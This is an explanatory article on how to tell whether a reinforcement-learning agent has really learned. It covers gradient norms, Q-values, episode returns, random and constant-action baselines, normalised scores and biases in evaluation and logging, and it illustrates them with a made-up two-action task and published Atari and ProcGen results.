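# Gradient norms, Q-values and episode returns as evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent is learning

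## What has to be shown before an agent can be said to have learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, works out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train agents to play backgammon and Atari video games, and now use it to train language models. Training runs are long and noisy, so researchers judge progress from a handful of logged numbers. Three of these are often taken as proof that an agent is learning rather than acting at random: the size of the gradients in each layer of its neural network (the derivatives used to update the network's weights), its Q-values (its predictions of future reward) and its episode returns (the reward it actually collects).

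Random behaviour can easily be mistaken for learning. When OpenAI (2017) released Baselines, a set of reference implementations of reinforcement-learning algorithms, the announcement included a video of an agent taking random actions in the Atari game H.E.R.O. The company warned that if you saw this behaviour early in training, it would be "really easy to trick yourself into believing that the agent is learning". It advised comparing every agent with a random one.

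*Simulation-Driven Reinforcement Learning in Queuing Network Routing Optimization* (2025) treats a plot of average reward per episode as the agent's learning curve, and takes a loss that falls and then levels off as a sign that the agent "is learning to maximize the Q values effectively". That loss is the negative of the agent's own Q-values, so its fall shows that the agent has come to pick actions it rates highly, but doesn't show whether those ratings are accurate.

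### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in an Atari game, the picture on the screen) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. An episode is one complete sequence of steps, such as one game, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it. Many algorithms discount this sum, multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17 (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

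The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A random policy ignores the observation and picks every action with equal probability. Most agents act partly at random while they train, because an agent that always took the action it currently rates best would never find out whether another earns more reward. The exploration rate, ε (epsilon), is the probability that the agent takes a random action instead of the one it rates best. Designers usually start it high and lower it on a fixed schedule. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven Atari games and lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of each. Because ε started at 1, each agent began with a random policy, whatever its network computed.

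### A made-up task: two actions and noisy rewards

Real tasks are too large to check by hand, so the calculations here use a made-up one, the choice task. An episode has 20 steps. At each step the agent observes only the step number and chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A gives an average reward of 0.6 and B gives 0.4, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to each reward. Rewards are not discounted. A choice affects only the reward at that step, so the task is a series of 20 identical "bandit" problems, in which actions affect the agent's reward but not its surroundings.

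The best policy always takes A and averages 20 × 0.6 = 12 per episode. The worst always takes B and averages 8. A random policy averages 0.5 per step, or 10 per episode. The noise contributes a variance of 1 per step, and the random switching between means of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.01, so the random policy's return has a variance of 20 × 1.01 = 20.2 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The gap between random and perfect play is 2, less than half a standard deviation, so about one random episode in three scores above the best policy's average of 12.

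The task also has a null version, in which both actions give a reward of 0.5. Every policy then averages a return of 10, so there is nothing to learn, and better choices cannot explain any curve an agent produces.

### Two ways to train an agent

Methods of the first family learn values and derive the policy from them. In deep Q-learning, the method of Mnih and colleagues, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value for each action, which predicts the return the agent will get after taking that action in that state. The policy needs no separate network because the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with probability ε it takes a random one.

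To train the network, the agent stores each step it takes as a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, and later draws random batches from the store. For each record it computes a training target:

y = r + γ × (the highest Q-value that an older copy of the network gives for any action in s′)

If the episode ended at that step, the target is r. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the target minus the prediction, y − Q(s, a), and the loss is the mean squared TD error over the batch. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The older copy is updated only occasionally. Without it, the network would be, in Murphy's phrase, "chasing its own tail", because every adjustment to the predictions would also shift the targets.

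Suppose an agent in the choice task already has perfect Q-values. At step 20 they are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At step 19 the Q-value of A is 1.2, which is 0.6 for that step plus 0.6 for the best choice at step 20. If the agent takes A at step 19 and the noisy reward happens to be 1.3, the target is 1.3 + 0.6 = 1.9 and the TD error is 0.7, so this record adds 0.49 to the loss. The error comes entirely from noise in the reward. Averaged over many fresh records, this perfect agent's squared error is 1, the variance of the noise, and its weights keep moving for as long as training lasts.

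Mnih and colleagues point out that the targets in deep Q-learning depend on the network's own weights, whereas in supervised learning they are fixed before training begins. A falling loss can therefore mean that the network agrees better with an older copy of itself, and the two can agree on wrong values.

Policy-gradient methods, the other family, skip the detour through values and adjust the policy directly. The network, with weights θ, puts out a probability π(a | s) for each action. The basic update after an action is

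θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, G is the return that followed the action, and b is a baseline, typically the return the agent expected from that state. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. If the return beat the baseline, the weights move that way, and if it fell short they move the opposite way. The baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and cuts its noise. Many agents train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state and so supply the baseline, and the critic's predictions then play much the same part in the logs as Q-values do. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, while Q-learning with a neural network may diverge. The price is a high-variance gradient estimate and often slow progress.

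The choice task illustrates how high the variance is. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ, picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and starts at θ = 0, where A and B are equally likely. Each choice affects only its own reward, so that reward can be used as G, with b = 0.5 and α = 0.1. When the agent takes A and gets a reward of 1.3, θ rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, and the probability of A goes from 50% to 51%. When it takes B and gets a reward of 1.3, θ falls by the same 0.04. A has the higher average reward, so the average update favours A, but only by 0.005 per step. The standard deviation of a single update is 0.05, ten times the average update.

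### Four claims inside "it is learning"

Someone who says that an agent is learning may mean any of four things, each of which usually takes more evidence than the one before:

1. The weights are changing.
2. The policy is changing.
3. The policy beats a random one.
4. The reward caused the improvement.

Gradient norms help show whether the weights are changing. Q-values help show whether the policy is changing, because a Q-learning agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Returns help show whether the policy beats a random one, and they can also help show whether the reward caused the improvement if there is a suitable control run for comparison.

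An agent's weights almost always change during training. The perfect agent above still has TD errors, which produce gradients and move the weights, and so does an agent on the null version. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) makes sensible, modest use of gradient norms. It treats very large values as a sign of exploding gradients and values near zero as a sign of vanishing updates, and it measures performance separately by the average return in periodic test episodes. A zero gradient can also reveal a bug. OpenAI describes how programmers misread the original deep Q-learning recipe and clipped the loss instead of the error term. The gradient then became zero on the records where the prediction was furthest off, and looking at the gradients was enough to spot the mistake. The size of the gradient is a poor guide to success, though.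 In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics tasks of three sizes. Performance fell as the tasks grew, while the network's weights grew most on the largest tasks and the gradients were biggest on the smallest. They concluded that gradient magnitude alone does not explain the ordering.

A policy can change a lot with very little training, so change alone is weak evidence that an agent has learned. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in deep Q-learning on Atari games, the top-rated action switched in roughly 10% of states after a single update. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that such a change would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, the top action still switched in about 5% of states per update, so most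 of this churn is probably not improvement. It did supply exploration, which let the agents learn well in many games with ε set to zero.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the null version of the choice task, where both actions give the same reward. The policy-gradient updates average exactly zero, but their noise is as large as before. After 100 steps, or five episodes, θ has typically moved about 0.5 from its starting point, enough for the agent to pick one action about 62% of the time, which an observer would see as a preference forming.

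Q-values are also attractive as evidence because their curves can be smoother than those of returns. Mnih and colleagues found the average return during training so noisy that the agent seemed to make no steady progress, since a small change in the weights can send it into quite different states. They also tracked the average of the highest Q-value in each of a fixed set of states, which rose much more smoothly. But Q-values are predictions and need checking against actual returns. These predictions can be inaccurate even when the agent does well. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training levels, the one with the higher returns had a critic whose predictions ranked outcomes less accurately.

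Evidence that a policy beats a random one has to come from the reward the agent collects. OpenAI asked for this comparison, and Mnih and colleagues made it possible by printing the scores of random play beside their own (at Pong, for instance, random play scored −20.4 and their agent scored 20). In the choice task, the agent's average return must be above 10. A few good episodes are not enough, because a third of random episodes score more than 12. The scoring code also needs checking. OpenAI found subtle bugs in six of the ten popular reimplementations it examined, and some bugs in the sample inflated the reported scores.

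An agent can beat a random policy without having learned anything. In the choice task, an untrained network that happens to rate A above B at every step and acts without exploration will average 12, the best possible score. The four claims therefore do not form a strict sequence in which each implies the ones before it, since this agent beats random play although neither its weights nor its policy has changed.

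When people say an agent has learned, they usually mean that the reward caused the improvement, and none of the three signals can establish this from a single ordinary run. Language models provide the clearest example. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a version of the model OLMo-2 that solved 20.5% of held-out maths problems and trained it with randomly assigned rewards on prompts whose questions were random text. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the prompts also lacked the maths instruction, no run got above 23%, which suggests that training was drawing out an ability the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a standard maths test with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Anyone who had logged only the run with correct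 rewards would have credited the reward with all 29.1 points, although most of that gain also occurred with uninformative rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why, though leaked test questions are one possible explanation.

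## Measuring what an agent scores without learning

Three reference policies are worth running beside a trained agent: a random policy, a policy that always takes the same action, and the agent's network with untrained weights. None of them needs training, so the comparison takes little compute.

### Running the reference policies

The script that scores the trained agent can also measure what an agent scores without learning, with a change only to the part that chooses the action. The first baseline is the score from picking actions uniformly at random. The second is the highest score from repeating any single action. The third comes from a few dozen freshly initialised networks, each acting under the same rule as the trained agent.

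Everything else should stay the same, including the wrappers, which are layers of code between the agent and the environment. A wrapper may repeat each action for several frames, end an episode early or rescale the rewards, and any of these can change the random score. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 during training but reported real game scores, so comparing a random score in one unit with an agent's score in the other would be meaningless.

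Copying the random score from a published table is risky. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that Atari papers differ in when an episode ends, how many frames an action lasts and how much randomness the game contains, and that researchers frequently ignore these differences when they compare results. Published random scores also differ. For the game Seaquest, the score is 108 in the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, 110 in Mnih and colleagues' paper and 68.4 in the same group's 2015 follow-up. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduces the 68.4 figure as the standard reference.

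A change to the environment can also help an agent that never learns. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, sent agents back to the start at random moments during training and found that they learned faster. Resets might have caused this simply by helping any agent reach the goal sooner, even one moving at random, so they tested a random walker with the same resets. The learner's speed-up was larger than the walker's at every reset rate. In a second environment, frequent resets slowed the walker down but still sped up the learner.

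How a trained agent compares with a random policy also depends on the rule it uses to choose actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on eight ProcGen games, which generate their levels by program, and scored a random policy on the same levels with the same code. In the game miner, random play scored 1.17 on levels the agents had not seen. The trained agents scored 5.93 when they drew actions from their learned probabilities, and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. The weights were the same under both rules, but always taking the most probable action scored below random play in all six runs. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes an action it only slightly prefers can repeat a failing path for ever, whereas random play would eventually leave it.

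### How many episodes to run

The average return over n episodes has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single episode's return. In the choice task, σ is about 4.5 for the random policy, so 20 episodes give a standard error of 1.0, which is half the gap between random and perfect play. Estimating the random policy's average return to within 0.2, a tenth of that gap, at two standard errors takes (2 × 4.5 / 0.2)² episodes, or roughly 2,000.

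A pilot of 100 episodes is usually enough to estimate σ, and the formula then gives the number of episodes for the real measurement. That number varies a lot between tasks. The ProcGen game heist gives a reward of either 10 or nothing, and random play wins about 32% of unseen levels, so σ is about 4.6. Keshari's 384 episodes give a standard error of 0.24, which is small enough to place the random score at 3.15 but too large to detect an advantage of a few tenths. Pong needs far fewer episodes because a random player loses nearly every point, so σ is small.

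### Random play and constant actions on Atari

Mnih and colleagues reported the scores below in 2013, and later agents have far surpassed most of them. Sarsa is an algorithm similar to Q-learning, and here it learned from hand-designed features of the screen. The human scores are from an expert player after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random | Sarsa | Deep Q-learning | Human |
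|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. Random play scores −20.4, so it wins a little over half a point per game. Sarsa's −19 is only slightly better, since it won about two points per game and lost 21. Deep Q-learning won 21 points per game and lost about one.

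Random play is a weaker baseline than a constant-action policy, which repeats one action throughout a game. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports scores for random play, for the best single action in each game, and for a policy that takes a fixed action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The paper's learning agents beat all of these baselines in 40 of 55 games. In some of the others, such as Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, which avoids losing points.

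Two entries in the Sarsa column above appear to come from these baselines. Bellemare and colleagues report 996.0 for the constant-action policy at Beam Rider and 270.5 for the 95% variant at Space Invaders, and Mnih and colleagues list 996 and 271 for Sarsa. If the entries do come from these baselines, two of the scores presented as learned results for comparison with deep Q-learning came from policies that had learned nothing. Deep Q-learning beat both comfortably, so its result stands. But a constant action at Beam Rider scores 2.8 times as much as random play, so an agent that scored 900 there would look successful if compared only with random play, even though it did worse than the constant action.

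### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a less obvious reference because, unlike a constant action, it can respond to what it observes. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured how well such networks score on five small physics tasks that researchers often use to test new algorithms. They built networks with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each. For each size, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard normal distribution and ran every network for 20 episodes without adjusting its weights. The "solved" scores come from public leaderboards.

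| Task | Solved at | Best with no hidden layer | Best with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous (rock a car out of a valley, variable force) | 90 | 0 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar (the same, three fixed actions) | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum (swing up a pendulum and hold it) | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |

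In CartPole, over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer, which have only eight weights, solved the task, so you would expect to find a solution after about 33 guesses. Guessing also solved MountainCarContinuous, but rarely and only with the larger networks. A two-layer network at the 99.9th percentile averaged 73.5, short of the solved score. In MountainCar, most networks got the lowest possible score, and the best came within about ten points of the threshold. In Acrobot, the best were 16 points short. Pendulum was the only task where guessing did not come close to a solution.

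None of these scores involved gradual learning, because the 10,000 networks were independent of one another and their rewards were used only to rank them afterwards. The CartPole result measures how much of the space of possible weights already gives a good controller. Yet a plot of the best score found so far would climb in steps and level off at 200, much like a learning curve. Anyone who trains an agent on CartPole from many seeds and reports the best run is also partly selecting the best of many random networks.

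The choice task is even easier. Consider a network with two weights and no hidden layer, which multiplies the step number by one weight to rate A and by the other to rate B. It picks A at all 20 steps if the first weight is larger, and B at all 20 steps otherwise. Half of all random networks are therefore perfect and average 12, and the other half average 8. This makes a single untrained network a poor reference, and it takes a few dozen to show the spread. Their overall average is 10, the same as random play.

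Picking the best of many networks also favors those that got lucky. In the null version of the task, every network truly averages 10, and the mean of 20 episodes has a standard error of 1. The best of 10,000 networks would be expected to show a mean of about 13.9, which is higher than perfect play in the real task. Scoring that network again on fresh episodes removes the inflation, and its average will fall back to about 10. The best constant action needs rescoring for the same reason, though its score is inflated much less because there are only a handful of actions.

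These percentages do not apply to large networks, whose initial weights are usually much smaller than the ones Oller and colleagues sampled. The study also did not cover tasks with images as input. The reference score has to be measured with the architecture and initialisation in use.

### The normalised score

To compare games with different scales, researchers usually convert an agent's return into a normalised score:

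normalised score = (agent − random) / (strong player − random)

The strong player may be a human expert or the best possible policy, if that can be calculated. Random play has a normalized score of 0 and the strong player has 1. Deep Q-learning scores (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2) = 5.6 at Breakout, 2.3 at Pong and 0.06 at Seaquest, even though its raw Seaquest score is more than 15 times the random one.

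Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, applied the formula to a network trained to solve small navigation tasks. They averaged the random and optimal returns over 2,000 episodes each, using the same procedure they used to score the agent, and noted that noise can push a near-optimal policy's score slightly above 1. Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) also measured the random score with their own evaluation code, over five seeds of 128 episodes, in *Co-Design Gym*, a benchmark in which algorithms design both a robot's body and its policy.

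Errors in the random score can change the normalised score a lot, because the random score appears in both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose an agent in the choice task truly averages 11, for a normalised score of 0.5. If a 20-episode estimate of the random score is 11, the agent's normalised score becomes 0, and if the estimate is 9, it becomes 0.67. Both estimates are only one standard error from the true value of 10.

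The formula gives misleading results when the random and strong scores are close together. Bellemare and colleagues compared their agents with a much weaker human player, who scored 156 at Seaquest against 108 for random play. Using those figures, deep Q-learning's score of 1,705 normalises to 33. With the 2013 references it normalises to 0.06, and with the 2015 references, where the human scored 42,054.7, to 0.04. At Boxing, Bellemare and colleagues' human player scored −2 and random play −1, so the denominator is negative and an agent's normalised score falls as it plays better.

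Averages across games have the same problem. Deep Q-learning's mean normalised score of 1.43 over the seven games above sounds superhuman, but the median is 0.53 and Breakout alone supplies more than half of the total. Printing the raw agent, random and strong-player scores beside any normalised score is safer.

### What beating random play proves

An agent's returns must beat those of random play to be evidence that it plays better than chance. Comparing the two can also expose learning that doesn't transfer. Keshari's longer heist runs scored 6.94 on the training levels, against 3.54 for random play, but on new levels they scored 3.00 against 3.15. However, an agent can improve without beating random play. If a network in the choice task starts out always picking B and training raises its score from 8 to 9.5, it has improved but still trails random play.

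Passing the test proves much less. Repeating a single action passes it at Beam Rider, and so does replaying a memorised sequence of actions in a game without randomness. ProcGen has a stricter reference, a policy that its creators trained with the screen masked out. Keshari's dodgeball agents scored 1.09, well above the 0.47 for random play but below the masked policy's published score of 1.5. The 1.09 and 1.5 come from different evaluation code, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents had learned little that depended on seeing the game.

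An agent should therefore have to beat the highest of the reference scores, all measured in the same environment, and a test across several runs should check that the margin isn't luck. This standard doesn't work in the choice task, because always picking A is the best policy and no agent can beat it. The remaining option is to compare each run with its own starting network. A run that starts at 8 and ends at 12 has improved, but an agent trained on scrambled rewards can improve too. Those rewards carry no information about its actions, yet it drifts towards one action, as in the null version, and about half the time that action is A.

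## Recording and reading episode returns

A return curve is a running average. Its shape depends on what the agent has learned, but also on which episodes are included, how many episodes each point averages, and which version of the reward the software sums.

### What the logged number averages

Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, logs two kinds of return, according to its *Logger* page. The first is the average over the last 100 training episodes, which the agent plays while it explores and learns. The second comes from separate evaluation episodes, which are not used for training. The page's example log shows −227 for the first and −157 for the second at the same point in the same run.

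A 100-episode average lags behind the agent's current performance. Suppose an agent in the choice task acts at random for 500 episodes and then, after a single update, always takes A. Its true average return jumps from 10 to 12, but the logged curve climbs over the next 100 episodes and looks like gradual learning. The average also has a standard error of about 0.45. Neighbouring points share 99 of their 100 episodes, so this noise appears as slow drifts that are easy to mistake for trends.

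The logged rewards may differ from the task's rewards. Besides the clipping to 1 or −1 mentioned earlier, Machado and colleagues describe agents that divide every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they receive. In the choice task, a reward from A is positive about 73% of the time and one from B about 66%, so clipped rewards average 0.45 for A and 0.31 for B. The log then shows an average of 9.0 per episode for perfect play and 7.6 for random play. Comparing that 9.0 with the random policy's unclipped score of 10 would make a perfect agent look worse than chance. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* page recommends applying the library's Monitor wrapper to the environment before any other wrapper, so that it records the original rewards and episode lengths.

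Researchers also disagree about when an episode ends. Some end a training episode when the agent loses a life, which gives it a hint about the game that other agents don't get. Machado and colleagues recommend ending it only when the game is over. In easy Atari games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time limit. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. They judged one published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, almost certainly wrong because it seemed impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

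The horizontal axis should count steps or frames, not episodes. In many games a better agent plays longer episodes, so it gets more training data from the same number of episodes.

### Training episodes and evaluation episodes

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the two kinds of return online and offline, and warns that their curves can look similar despite measuring different things. Online returns measure how much reward the agent collects while it learns, so they reflect the reward it loses by exploring. Offline returns measure how well the current policy would do if training stopped now. An agent that explores recklessly throughout training can have poor online returns and excellent offline ones.

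Machado and colleagues prefer online returns because they want agents that perform well while learning. They recommend reporting the average return over the last k training episodes at several fixed points in the run. Offline returns are easier to interpret when deciding whether an agent has learned anything, because every episode in the average comes from one fixed policy and the same script can score the reference policies.

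Training returns can underestimate or overestimate an agent's performance. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* describes the training curve as a good proxy that underestimates true performance, because most algorithms add exploration noise during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can also overestimate performance. The training average includes episodes from earlier policies, so when an update makes the policy worse, the average falls late or only slightly. Their training estimates were smoother than the true returns and often kept rising steadily while the true returns dropped.

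The Stable-Baselines3 guide suggests 5 to 20 test episodes per evaluation. Whether that is enough depends on the task. In the choice task, the number of episodes needed to distinguish perfect play from random play, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = (σ₁² + σ₂²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference in means)²

= (20 + 20.2) × 7.84 / 2² ≈ 79

so each policy needs about 80 episodes. Five episodes give a standard error of 2.0, as large as the whole gap between the two policies.

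On other tasks, five episodes can be enough to rank the policies from a single run. Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked the policies within each of their runs using 500 episodes per policy, then again using only five. The average rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 on a lunar-landing task to 0.98 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The policies in a run range from nearly useless to good, so ranking them is easier than separating two policies of similar quality.

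### Why the curve jumps

A return curve can jump between neighbouring evaluations even when each one uses many episodes, because a small change in the weights can greatly change the policy's true return as errors compound over an episode. In a 200-step task where one mistake ends the attempt, an agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps completes 82% of its attempts, and one that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes 13%. An update that adds mistakes on fewer than 1% of steps can therefore cut the success rate by a factor of six.

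*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) isolates this effect in behaviour cloning, where a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The researchers scored the policy after every gradient step and found very large swings in reward from one step to the next, while the training loss varied by less than 1% of its range. Shifting targets and changing data, which also disturb reinforcement learning, can't explain these swings because behaviour cloning trains on a fixed set of examples with fixed targets.

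Each choice in the choice task affects only its own reward, so errors don't compound, but the curve can still jump. If the two-weight network described earlier has weights of 0.501 for A and 0.500 for B, lowering A's weight by 0.002 switches all 20 choices from A to B, and the average return falls from 12 to 8.

The training method also affects how much disturbance a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) describes an experiment that made 64 randomly perturbed copies of each trained policy and measured how large the perturbation had to be before half of the copies could no longer do the task. It compared policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, with policies trained with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move towards those that score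 well. The evolved policies tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large, depending on the thresholds used. A PPO agent's return curve may therefore jump more than an evolved agent's, even if both have learned equally well.

### Smoothing and the best checkpoint

Smoothing makes a jumpy curve easier to read. A common method is the exponential moving average, which calculates each new point as α times the latest return plus (1 − α) times the previous point. With α = 0.05, it reduces noise about as much as averaging 39 episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues warn that smoothing can hide the peaks and drops of individual policies, making a run whose policy deteriorated look like steady progress. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) plots the raw returns behind the smoothed line, which helps prevent this.

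That paper also takes the highest 100-episode average in a run as the agent's peak performance, which favours lucky stretches. If a random policy plays 5,000 episodes of the choice task, the best of the 50 separate 100-episode blocks averages about 11.0, and the best sliding window scores at least as high. The reported peak would then be halfway between random and perfect play even without any learning.

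The error grows when each evaluation uses fewer episodes. Researchers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, and score each one. Suppose someone evaluates a random policy at 50 checkpoints with 10 episodes each. Every checkpoint truly averages 10, and each score has a standard error of 4.5/√10 = 1.42. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.25 standard errors above the mean on average, so the expected best score is

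10 + 2.25 × 1.42 ≈ 13.2

which is above the best policy's true average of 12. In 98% of such runs, at least one checkpoint scores more than 12. A test that compared the best checkpoint with random play and ignored the other 49 would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the "improvement" would typically count as significant.

The selection bias is harmless if it affects only which checkpoint the researcher keeps. Machado and colleagues recommend evaluating that checkpoint again on independent episodes before reporting its score. The same remedy applies when picking the best of many untrained networks.

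A best score also doesn't show whether performance later declined. In the Atari game Centipede, Machado and colleagues trained a version of Sarsa that reached a high score early and then lost it, while deep Q-learning peaked much lower but kept more of its gains. Sarsa would still rank first in a table of best scores. For this reason, Toromanoff and colleagues report the mean score over 100 consecutive training episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, using whatever policy the agent has at that point.

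The best single episode is an even weaker summary. Mnih and colleagues reported both the best and average scores for deep Q-learning because the published results for a rival method covered only its best episodes. On Q*bert, the best score was 4,500 and the average was 1,952.

### Which policy to keep from a run

Curves that rise and fall also raise a practical question, namely which of the many policies in a run to keep. Echevarrieta and colleagues studied it by training PPO agents on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds per task. They estimated the true return of every policy along the way from 500 episodes that played no part in the selection. They then compared three rules:

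- "Last" keeps the final policy. This is what Stable-Baselines3 does by default.
- "Train" keeps the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, here the last 50.
- "Validation" pauses now and then to score the current policy on five extra episodes, always from the same five starting states, and keeps the best scorer. The researchers limited the cost of these episodes to about 20% of the cost of training.

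They measured how far a run had slipped with a quantity called degradation. It is the gap in true average return between the best policy so far and the current one, divided by the gap between the best policy and either the average of all policies so far or the current policy, whichever is lower. A value of 0 means the current policy is the best yet. If four successive policies in the choice task had true average returns of 8, 9, 12 and 11, the best would be 12 and the average 10, so degradation would be (12 − 11)/(12 − 10) = 0.5. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on the lunar-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot.

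Validation picked a better policy than either "last" or "train" in about 66% of comparisons. Its advantage grew with instability. Excluding ties, it beat the last policy in 66% of cases where degradation was low, 95% where it was moderate and 100% where it was high. "Last" and "train" tied in 31% of their comparisons. Enlarging the window of training episodes didn't reliably help "train", and on two tasks it made the estimates worse by including episodes from increasingly outdated policies.

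These win rates don't show how much the rules differed in return, and the difference was often small. The researchers also scored each rule by the share of the gap between a run's worst and best policies that it recovered. The median share was above 75% in 61 of 63 combinations of task, training phase and rule. In the four-policy example, keeping the last policy would recover exactly 75%, since (11 − 8)/(12 − 8) = 0.75. So keeping the last policy is a sensible default on stable tasks. The comparison may also favour validation slightly, because the researchers chose its settings for their accuracy on these same tasks, although they tuned "train" the same way. The study covers only PPO, and other algorithms may produce different patterns of rise and fall.

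Validation helps to find a good policy, but the highest validation score tends to overestimate that policy's performance because it was selected for being the highest. The reported score should come from new episodes, like the 500 the researchers used as their standard.

### Short episodes finish first

A logged return curve can rise smoothly at the start of training even if the policy never changes. This can happen when an agent trains in many copies of the environment at once, a common way to collect data faster. Each copy resets when its episode ends (Towers, 2025, *Deep Dive*), and the log receives an episode's return only when that episode is complete. Short episodes therefore enter the log first, and the curve rises as longer ones finish if longer episodes earn higher returns.

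Take a task that pays 1 for every step until the agent fails, and a random policy that fails with probability 1/22 at each step. Its episode lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 22, so its true average return is 22. If q = 21/22 is the chance of surviving a step, the first episodes that finish within n steps have an average return of

22 − n × qⁿ / (1 − qⁿ)

For n = 10, qⁿ is 0.628 and the average is 22 − 16.9 = 5.1. The same formula gives 9.7 for episodes that finish within 22 steps, 16.6 within 50 and 21.0 within 100. With 1,000 copies, about 370 have finished their first episode by step 10, more than enough to fill the usual 100-episode window. The curve therefore starts far too low and roughly quadruples, even though the agent acts at random throughout. Where each step lowers the return, as in MountainCar, the early average is too high, because the episodes that finish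 first have the best returns. The choice task doesn't have this problem because all its episodes last 20 steps.

The same mistake can occur in evaluation code. *Evaluation*, a documentation page for the curriculum-learning library Syllabus, warns that saving the first 10 results from a set of parallel copies biases the score towards short episodes. In its example with 1,000 copies, about 45 episodes end on the first step, so the first 10 results would all be 1.

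Deciding in advance which episodes count avoids a bias toward short episodes. Stable-Baselines3's source code gives each copy of the environment a fixed quota, splitting 10 episodes across four copies as two, two, three and three. It ignores anything a copy produces after filling its quota and waits for the slowest copy to finish, so a long episode has the same chance of counting as a short one. The teaching notes *RL* describe a variant in which each finished copy stays idle until the others finish, which wastes some computing time but works well for evaluation.

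The Syllabus page adds that the script should reset every copy before each evaluation, so that no episode starts halfway through, and keep the wrappers the same, as when scoring the reference policies.

Quotas don't suit the training log, because training restarts each copy of the environment as soon as it finishes. A researcher can ignore the first stretch of the curve, up to several times the typical episode length, or log a random policy's returns with the same code and check whether that curve also rises. Starting the copies together can also disturb training. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that combining simultaneous resets with short stretches of data collection makes the training data shift in cycles, and proposes spreading the resets out.

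### High scores from memorised actions

An agent can reliably score well above random play on an Atari game while ignoring the screen. The original Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither did the first version of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run these games. The same actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could get a high score by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it.

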